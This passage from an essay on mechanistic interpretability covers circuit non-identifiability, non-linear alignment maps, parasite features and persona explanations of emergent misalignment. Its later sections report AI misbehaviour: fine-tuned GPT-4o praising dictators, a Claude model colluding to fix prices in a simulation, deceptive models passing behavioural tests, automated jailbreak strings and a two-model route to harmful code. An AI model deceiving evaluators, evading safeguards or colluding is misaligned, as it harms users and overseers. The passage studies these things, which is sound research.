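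The second strategy, "what-then-where", uses interventions from the start. Researchers choose a candidate algorithm and look for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values. They score each match by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT in at most three steps. They tested only two of these on the example network, and both scored perfectly. Altogether, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways.

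Some of these explanations conflict less than one might assume from the totals. If one layer computes a value and the next layer copies it, intervening on either layer can have the same effect, and a search like this would count both locations. A circuit can also pass the first test because it is one of two redundant routes to the answer. A complete explanation would then include both. But redundancy doesn't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations.

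Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks on single logic gates, with hidden layers two to five units wide. Among networks for which the search found at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose with width, from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

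It is unclear how far this extends to language models, which are much larger and learn much harder tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

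### Matching any algorithm to any network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Testing a story by intervention is supposed to rule these out, but whether it does depends on how researchers are allowed to translate the network's states into the proposed algorithm's variables.

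Networks often spread a value over many units, so researchers usually can't just swap one unit's activation. Instead they apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They replace some of the transformed numbers with those from another input, then reverse the transformation and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use only linear maps, typically rotations of the activation axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

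Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, a network that performs a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle number them all. This is true of texts.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
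3. At every layer, there is some state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption may sound strong, but Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random initial weights satisfy it almost surely.

The map in the proof is in effect an enormous lookup table. Because each layer distinguishes all the inputs, the map can turn a layer's state into numbers that each identify the whole input, and the input determines the algorithm's value at that step. Swapping numbers between inputs then creates combinations that never occur in normal operation. The map can translate each combination into any unused state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused states, because uncountably many states lead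 to each output and there are only countably many combinations. The map therefore contains the algorithm's intermediate steps, and the network does little more than tell inputs apart and produce each output.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on examples. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so where the computation appeared to happen depended on the kind of map. Non-linear maps even reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would be right about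 half the time.

Sutter and colleagues also used the task of completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. Their candidate algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the recipient accordingly. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though untrained models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to networks that perform the task correctly. In the task with four lists, however, non-linear maps never reached much above 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies the whole first list, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

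### Putnam's rock

Putnam raised a similar problem for the philosophy of mind in 1988, after turning against the functionalism he had proposed in the 1960s. He claimed that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

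Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s1 to s7 be the ranges of states it goes through in each of the seven minutes, and define two broader states:

a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

If a stands for A and b stands for B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. Putnam could have matched the rock to any other automaton in the same way. So if having a mind only requires implementing the right automaton, rocks have minds.

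Some philosophers object that a and b are unnatural states, much as Fodor objected to disjunctive laws. Chalmers finds this objection hard to make precise and replies instead that implementation depends on what a system *would* do in other circumstances. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it might not have gone from a to b. An automaton also normally has rules for states that it doesn't enter on a particular run. Putnam's construction matches only a single run, so it gives no reason to think that the rock would follow those rules.

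Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, which moves reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the different dial settings provide extra states to represent the parts of the automaton that a given run leaves out. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input, even if implementation requires the right counterfactuals. Chalmers responds by tying implementation to a more suitable class of automata, which a system must meet much stricter conditions to implement. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, examines the more modest difficulty that one system may implement several automata at once. This is closer to what Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks.

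Causal abstraction already includes the counterfactual requirement from Chalmers's reply to Putnam, because interchange interventions are counterfactual tests. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that an unrestricted map can pass every such test, so, as with the clock and the dial, someone who is free to choose how the states are paired can make almost anything fit.

Counterfactual tests can still expose a bad match if they include cases that weren't used to build the map. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The fully trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. So the maps that had worked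 on untrained models probably did so by memorizing facts about particular names.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists for all inputs but not that it can be learned from a sample. To construct the map in the proof, someone would already need to know what the network and the algorithm do on every input, so they would learn nothing new about the network from the match.

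### Simple maps can mislead too

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Sutter and colleagues compared two algorithms that always give the same answer, "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)". They trained a network to use the first and tested whether they could identify it using linear and non-linear maps. At the layer where they had built in the intermediate values, the first algorithm had a perfect score with linear maps and the second scored about 75%. With non-linear maps, the two scores were almost the same.

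Linear maps had an advantage here, though, because training had forced particular units to hold each intermediate value. Networks seem to store some kinds of information non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps could miss it. Allowing more complex maps makes false matches easier, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two risks. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports a related limit on its method for finding an algorithm's variables without starting from a candidate algorithm. When the relevant functions are non-linear, the method can recover the variables only up to an arbitrary reversible transformation.

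Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a map connects two things that are unrelated in the network. Suppose one layer of a language model holds two numbers, g and n. For the sentence "The man next to the counter…", both are −1. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes g to 1 but leaves n at −1. Later layers use only n, producing "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive, so the subject's gender has no effect on the verb.

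Now suppose that a researcher describes the layer by g and a new variable, w = n − 2g. This linear map loses no information. For "man", w is −1 + 2 = 1. The researcher changes g to its value for "woman" and leaves w alone. Translating back gives n = w + 2g = 1 + 2 = 3, so the model now chooses "are". Gender appears to control whether the verb is plural, but only because, under this map, changing g while keeping w fixed also changes n.

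Sutter and colleagues found a match of this kind in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. That example is harmless because nobody would propose that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. Their other main example concerns a feature that researchers had considered plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If a model stores whether to carry, replacing that value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that could control the answers of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B in this way.

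But the model hardly seems to use this feature when it adds. Removing the two directions that the map used reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated, as GPT-2's backup heads do, so the ablation isn't conclusive. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, which again suggests that the model hardly uses the feature. For the number of a sentence's subject, which the model does use to choose a verb, the corresponding directions could line up.

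### How to choose between explanations

In other sciences, researchers often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend that interpretability researchers do the same. They regard these "explanatory virtues" as evidence of truth, not just as conveniences, and give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary.

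Simplicity has at least three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. An explanation with three very complicated parts is simpler than one with ten trivial parts by the first measure, but may be less simple by the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the choice of measure an open problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The redundant heads in GPT-2 also suggest that training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest mechanism.

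An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it only make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this for an explanation E using its accuracy (the probability it gives to the observed data) and some measure k of its complexity:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − k(E)

E is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of this function, meaning that no slightly altered version scores higher. This counts against explanations patched to fit awkward results. But a function can have many local maxima, so several very different explanations could all be hard to vary.

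Fruitfulness is success in predicting data that weren't available when researchers devised the explanation. It was useful in the experiment with new names, which separated the trained model from the untrained one when the ordinary score did not. It won't always be so decisive, since two explanations can make the same predictions about every new case researchers try.

Ranking imperfect explanations also requires a measure of how good each one is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the strict definition of causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, so it can't show that one partial explanation is better than another. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a graded error score that combines results from many inputs and interventions.

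Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most optimistic about compact proofs, the method Wilson Wu and colleagues used to prove a minimum accuracy for each permutation network. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy with a proof that takes little computation to check. The method therefore tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

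Researchers can also require several methods to agree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to propose five principles for inferring a network's mechanism from observations. Llama's carrying feature supports this general approach, since interchange interventions gave evidence for the feature and ablation gave evidence against it. A second method is useful only if it could fail where the first succeeds, so training another linear map on the same sums would have added little.

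### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may likewise be satisfied with any explanation that works.

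This is reasonable when the explanations agree about everything the engineer might do, but riskier when they agree only on the cases someone has tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can lead to completely different claims about new data. Even the two compatible descriptions of network A lead to different predictions at x = y = 0.5.

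Finding only one explanation that fits wouldn't guarantee that it's true either. Sutter and colleagues note that the only match a researcher finds between an algorithm and a network could still depend on a parasite feature. The false carrying feature is useful for changing the tens digit of Llama's answers, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model adds.

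## Which explanations of AI behaviour do not describe internal mechanisms?

People explain AI behaviour in several ways that do not appear to describe internal mechanisms. They may show that a task is mathematically impossible for a certain kind of network, trace a mistake to how developers trained a model, attribute beliefs or a bad character to a chatbot, or blame the software around it. By contrast, someone who asks how Llama adds wants to know what happens inside the model, so only a description of its mechanism will answer the question.

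### Why a thousand units fail at XOR

Suppose someone makes a thousand attempts to train a single threshold unit to compute XOR, each from different starting weights, and every attempt fails. For inputs x and y, a unit with weights a and b and bias c outputs 1 if ax + by + c is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weights from one run explain which inputs that unit gets wrong. For example, if a = b = 1 and c = −0.5, the total for (1, 1) is 1.5, so the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0. But these weights don't explain why the other 999 runs failed.

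Minsky and Papert's theorem does explain it. To compute XOR, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- An output of 0 for (0, 0) requires c ≤ 0.
- An output of 0 for (1, 1) requires a + b + c ≤ 0.
- An output of 1 for (0, 1) requires b + c > 0.
- An output of 1 for (1, 0) requires a + c > 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c > 0. These can't both be true, so no weights will work.

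The proof covers every realizer, whether the weights are numbers in a computer, electrical resistances or the widths of water pipes, and whichever of the infinitely many possible values they take. A single threshold unit's weights affect which inputs it gets wrong, but not whether it gets any wrong.

Marc Lange discussed explanations of this kind in 2013. In his best-known example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Lange argued that this explanation works by showing that she was bound to fail, even if the laws of physics had been different, and not by describing causes.

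Carl Craver and Mark Povich replied in 2017 that the mathematics doesn't determine what explains what. If a mother has shared all her strawberries equally among three children, we can deduce that she didn't start with 23, but the equal sharing doesn't explain why. They concluded that something besides mathematics must make the original explanation a good one. The XOR proof likewise depends on how the unit works, because it assumes that the unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold. If the unit also received the product xy as an input, it could compute XOR by checking whether x + y − 2xy is more than 0.5.

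One of the proof's premises describes a type of mechanism, but the proof doesn't trace what happens in any particular unit. It covers all possible units, whereas describing every weight in the thousand failed units wouldn't show whether the next one might succeed.

### Mistakes that come from training

The XOR proof applies to a threshold unit however it was trained, but other explanations depend on the training. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains some mistakes of large language models by the task they were trained on, predicting the next word of Internet text. The paper compares this to explanations in biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds and have to find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that rely much less on stored seeds. The difference in how the birds live explains the difference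 in their memory without describing their brains.

One of their tests used a cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Moving every letter back 13 places decodes any message equally well. But in 2023, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The likely sentences came from a news site. To make the unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some of the words with improbable alternatives and shuffled the result, producing sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

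McCoy and colleagues had predicted this effect from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output, given an input, is proportional to:

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well a proposed answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a network's estimates are imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model estimates the first factor as 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for a near miss, but the near miss is 20 times as common. Multiplying the two factors gives the near miss a score of 2 and the right answer 0.9, so the model chooses the near miss. GPT-4 made errors that look like this. In one unlikely sentence, it changed the name "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users".

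*Embers of Autoregression* predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. Rot-2, a cipher that shifts each letter two places, is no harder than rot-13, but rot-13 is about 60 times more common on the Internet, and GPT-4 was much better at it.

Current models can decode simple ciphers that gave GPT-4 trouble. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) gave a short rot-13 message to several current models, and those from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all decoded it. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that models can also discover new attacks on real encryption schemes, including one that recovers SpoC's secret key. Neither result contradicts the claim by McCoy and colleagues that unlikely answers are harder for language models than likely ones. Sweigart's message was ordinary English, which should be the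 easy case.

A better test is a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than older models, particularly on rare tasks. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Rare tasks also sometimes took more reasoning tokens, even when o1 got them right. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

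This result fits the explanation, since o1's developers probably trained it on next-word prediction as well as reasoning. It isn't a strong test, though, because o1 may have differed from earlier models in many other ways. To show that next-word prediction causes the effect, researchers would ideally change the training objective and nothing else.

### Does the training objective explain anything by itself?

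Millière and Buckner's warning about mere redescription applies to the explanation "It was only predicting the next word." GPT-4 was predicting the next word when it gave right answers as well as wrong ones, so this doesn't explain why it got one message right and another wrong.

*Embers of Autoregression* mostly avoids this problem because it uses the objective to predict which messages a model will get wrong, and those predictions could have been false. But it doesn't explain how the model decodes messages. McCoy and colleagues say in a footnote that they aren't claiming language models actually calculate the two factors in Bayes' rule. Their analysis is at Marr's computational level, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also place it there in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*.

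McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect o1 as it writes each word or as it chooses between different lines of reasoning. Their explanation is compatible with both, so researchers would have to study the mechanism to find out where the effect occurs. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) provides some evidence about the mechanism by comparing models' step-by-step decoding accuracy on ciphers that shift letters by different amounts. Accuracy generally fell as the shift got larger, as it would if each step carried some risk of error. It rose again at 13, the most common shift on the Internet, which suggests memorization. Accuracy was also much higher for the most likely answers than for the least likely ones, so at least three factors seem to affect it.

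A mechanist could also point out that training affects a model's behaviour only through its weights. Two networks with the same weights behave the same way, even if one was trained for months and somebody typed in the other's weights by hand. The training history therefore adds nothing to a full account of the mechanism behind a single wrong answer.

A model's internal mechanisms can explain a single answer, but not a pattern shared across models. McCoy and colleagues found that all six language models they compared did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words. These models have different weights, so describing one model's weights can't explain why the others share its weakness, but their training on similar text can. That training also helps explain why each model has a mechanism that is sensitive to probability, and we can't explain why a model has certain weights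 by citing those weights.

### Beliefs, goals and gliders

People usually explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and goals, and they often do the same with machines. Starting in the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this practice, first using the example of a chess computer. Someone could predict the computer's next move from its electronics or its program, but most opponents know neither. They assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, work out its best move, and expect it to make that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It depends only on the program being good at chess, so it works whatever the program's mechanism.

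In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett addressed the worry that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. He argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, even if the description contains some errors. He used the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. After 400 steps it will have moved 100 squares, unless it hits something. Anyone can predict this without working out what each square does, although gliders aren't part of the rule. Dennett thought beliefs are real in much the same way as gliders.

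The main difficulty with these explanations is that the same behaviour can have different causes, and an observer may overestimate how far a pattern extends. Millière and Buckner give the example of tests that use stories to check whether children understand that someone else can have a false belief. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, which still required the same understanding, and GPT-3 did significantly worse. The model may have relied on patterns memorized from similar stories in its training data.

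Dennett could accept this result. Attributing an understanding of false beliefs to GPT-3 led to predictions about how it would answer the changed stories. Those predictions failed, so the pattern wasn't there. But nobody knew this until Ullman tried the right changes, and someone who understood the mechanism might have predicted the failure.

David Chalmers suggests a way to combine the two approaches in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to interpret a system's internal states as propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be cooler, or thinking that it will probably rain. His ultimate goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the system's relevant attitudes. Current methods fall well short of this. For example, a sparse autoencoder may find a feature that is active whenever a text is about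 Paris, but researchers can't tell from the feature alone whether the model represents Paris as being in France or has any goal involving Paris.

An explanation by belief can therefore be about a pattern in behaviour, as in Dennett's account, or about an internal state, as in Chalmers's proposal. The difference matters for deception, because a chatbot that gives a false answer may be lying or just mistaken, depending on whether it represents the answer as false. He et al. list separate questions about deception for each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, researchers have to define lying for an AI system and find out when it occurs. At the lower levels, they have to find out how the model represents the truth and which parts of the network combine that with an intention to deceive. These questions depend on each other, because researchers can't look for the mechanism of lying without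 some idea of what would count as a lie.

### Why insecure code led to praise for dictators

Explanations by character are more ambitious because they use one trait to explain many kinds of behaviour. The most studied example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave it some further training) on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 (Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course.

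*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains AI behaviour in terms of characters. To predict text, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people, real and fictional. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, which then answers users' questions. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For example, someone who slips security flaws into another person's code without warning is probably malicious or careless, and a malicious person is also more likely to admire dictators, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a security course is just being helpful.

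The same reasoning applies to a stranger result, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. The only obvious connection between these two mistakes is that someone in the nineteenth century might have made both.

Before Marks and colleagues published this account, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 that had become more active and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak,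 so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Nadaf went further with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave it the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. From these differences he obtained a small set of directions in activation space that represented the speaker's character before any harmful fine-tuning. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the speaker directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers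 misaligned.

### What the persona explains and what the features explain

The persona explanation and the features account for different things. The persona explanation shows why training GPT-4o on insecure code made it praise dictators, rather than just write more insecure code, since one sort of person does both. It also explains why the framing of the code mattered, and it can suggest what effect new training examples will have. Marks and colleagues use it to explain a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to openly ask for insecure code. The answers in the training data stay the same, but they no longer suggest malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

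The features are more useful for finding what inside the model produces the behaviour and for detecting or stopping it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero on their test of misalignment.

The two explanations also depend on each other. Wang and colleagues could call the feature a persona only because they had read the texts that activated it and recognised a type of character. Without that interpretation, they would have known that a certain direction in activation space changes the model's answers, but not why bad car-repair advice should strengthen it. The persona explanation needs evidence that the model represents characters. Nadaf found that the relevant directions already existed and already represented the speaker's character. This counts against a rival explanation,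 that broad misalignment is an accidental by-product of training changes that help with the narrow task but also happen to affect other behaviour.

His evidence is not conclusive, however. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes a narrow lesson spread. He also didn't reproduce Betley and colleagues' most important comparison. The first step of training on insecure code did push his model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on code with an educational framing. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. According to the persona explanation, the insecure-code models should have had the higher rates. His model is much smaller than GPT-4o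 and the rates are low, which may be relevant.

"The persona" may also be too simple a description of what changes. Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training data led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature produced any of these mixtures. Models trained on obviously terrible advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they also had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction.

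Three other papers from 2026 raise similar doubts. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will account for everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that fine-tuning both changes the Assistant's character and damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* distinguishes the disposition a model has learned from the persona it displays, because a model with a bad disposition may behave well until a particular prompt triggers it.

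Internal evidence can also explain things that the persona explanation leaves out. Misaligned models answer some questions badly and others well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the harmful fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that picked up traits from stories about human characters, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. The paper suggests that a model uses overlapping representations for these characters and for the Assistant. This claim about internal states explains why a trait could pass from one to the other.

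### When the character isn't enough

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their own explanation is. They discuss several cases in which the system's behaviour might surprise us even if we knew everything about the Assistant's beliefs, goals and personality.

In one experiment, a user proposes to toss a coin. Heads means the Assistant gets a simple problem about dice, and tails means it has to help poison a city's water supply. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations of this experiment, the version of the model without the later training usually gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant would obviously prefer heads, and its preferences seem to affect what the model writes even in the user's message, but the persona selection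 model doesn't explain how.

Marks and colleagues also discuss meaningless strings of text, found by automated search, that can make a model comply with harmful requests. No human character would become more helpful to criminals after reading one of these strings. Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit something like a bug in the language model, which then portrays the Assistant badly. Dennett made the same point about his chess computer. Its opponents can ignore the program as long as the computer plays well, but if it starts making illegal moves, they need to know how it works.

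Researchers could defend any explanation that appeals to an AI's character by blaming a bug whenever the explanation fails. This defence is reasonable only if they can find the bug independently, which requires a description of the mechanism.

### The same model in different surroundings

A model can behave very differently depending on the software around it, even when its weights stay the same. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied language models working as agents, which issue one command after another and receive the results. Before each command, the model can write out its reasoning. The surrounding software then determines whether that reasoning stays in the history the model receives at the next turn.

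In a plain-text format, keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history had a large effect on how often it wrote new reasoning. The model wrote almost no reasoning (fewer than 20 characters) in 87% of its turns when the history kept only the commands, and in 13% when it kept the reasoning as well. For the version without later training, the figures were 82% and 16%. In a chat format, the model wrote some reasoning at every turn, and removing earlier reasoning from the history increased the length of new reasoning from about 3,600 to 8,300 characters per turn.

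Suppose that a company's agent has stopped reasoning in one product, while the same model still reasons in another. The model's weights can't explain the difference because they are the same in both products. The explanation has to include something that differs between them, which here is the format and contents of the history.

Ordinary conversations can show a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Philippe Laban's team gave models the same tasks either in one message or split across several. Splitting the tasks lowered performance by 33% in recent models and 39% in older ones.

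A model's surroundings can also include other agents. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can produce harmful code by combining two models even if neither would produce it alone. A strong but well-behaved model solves the difficult parts, which look harmless in isolation, and a weak model without good safeguards does the rest. A researcher who examined the strong model would find it answering innocent questions, as it normally does.

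A mechanist can reasonably reply to these examples that the model, the history and the software that edits the history are all parts of a larger mechanism, and that deleting the reasoning from the history intervenes on one of those parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability is narrower and covers only the model. Studying the model could still reveal why a history without reasoning leads it to stop reasoning in one format but not in the other.

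The boundary is harder to draw when the surroundings include people. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business as profitably as possible and agreed with other sellers to fix prices. In a real market, sellers' reasons for such an agreement might include the number of competitors, the law and the chance of getting caught. One could call the whole market a mechanism, but economists would be the people to describe it.

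### If researchers knew the whole mechanism

If researchers had a complete and correct account of a model's internal mechanism, at every level of detail, it would include some of these explanations. For example, if Chalmers's thought logging succeeded, "it gave that answer because it believed the shop was closed" would describe an internal state and its effect, so there would be no reason to deny that the explanation is mechanistic. Explanations that refer to the model's surroundings would also need a wider boundary around the mechanism, but they already refer to parts, such as the history, that researchers can change and test.

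A complete account of a model's internal mechanisms would support or correct explanations by persona, but it wouldn't make them unnecessary. Researchers could use it to find out whether fine-tuning had strengthened one bad character, mixed several, or damaged the model's ability to portray any. They could also separate real exceptions to these explanations from convenient excuses. But a developer choosing between two sets of training examples doesn't yet have a trained model to examine, so it would still help to ask what sort of person would have written each set.

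Knowing the internal mechanism would leave questions about training largely unanswered. It would explain how a model's sensitivity to probable text produces a wrong answer, but not why training gave so many different models that sensitivity. Researchers can study training step by step, as Nadaf did with the first step of fine-tuning, and this can reasonably be called a search for mechanisms. But they would be mechanisms of the training process, which has finished by the time anyone uses the model.

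The four inequalities in the XOR proof show that no weights let a single threshold unit compute XOR. Even a full description of every threshold unit ever built could not replace this proof, because it would leave open whether some untried weights might work.

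## What should mechanistic interpretability aim to explain?

People study AI models for different purposes. A company about to release a model wants to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. If the model has a fault, its engineers need to know where to intervene, and a regulator may ask whether other companies' models have the same fault. A description of one model's mechanism helps with some of these purposes much more than others, so researchers disagree about how complete that description should be.

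### A brain scan for AI

Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) for understanding models as fully as possible. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. Developers would then treat any problems they found and scan the model again, as a doctor might.

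He doesn't think tests of behaviour can do this alone, because a deceptive model would try to behave well during the tests. He compares relying on them to asking people whether they are terrorists. An honest model and a deceptive one could give the same answers on every test, just as XOR networks A and B give the same outputs on all four inputs. More tests of the same kind wouldn't tell the two models apart, but examining their internal workings might.

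Amodei also thinks the goal is within reach. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and begun to trace how features combine. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which helped to produce "Austin". Separately, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably through interpretability by 2027.

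But he also estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete map, but less of one for diagnosis, since a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what each neuron does.

### Should researchers start from the top?

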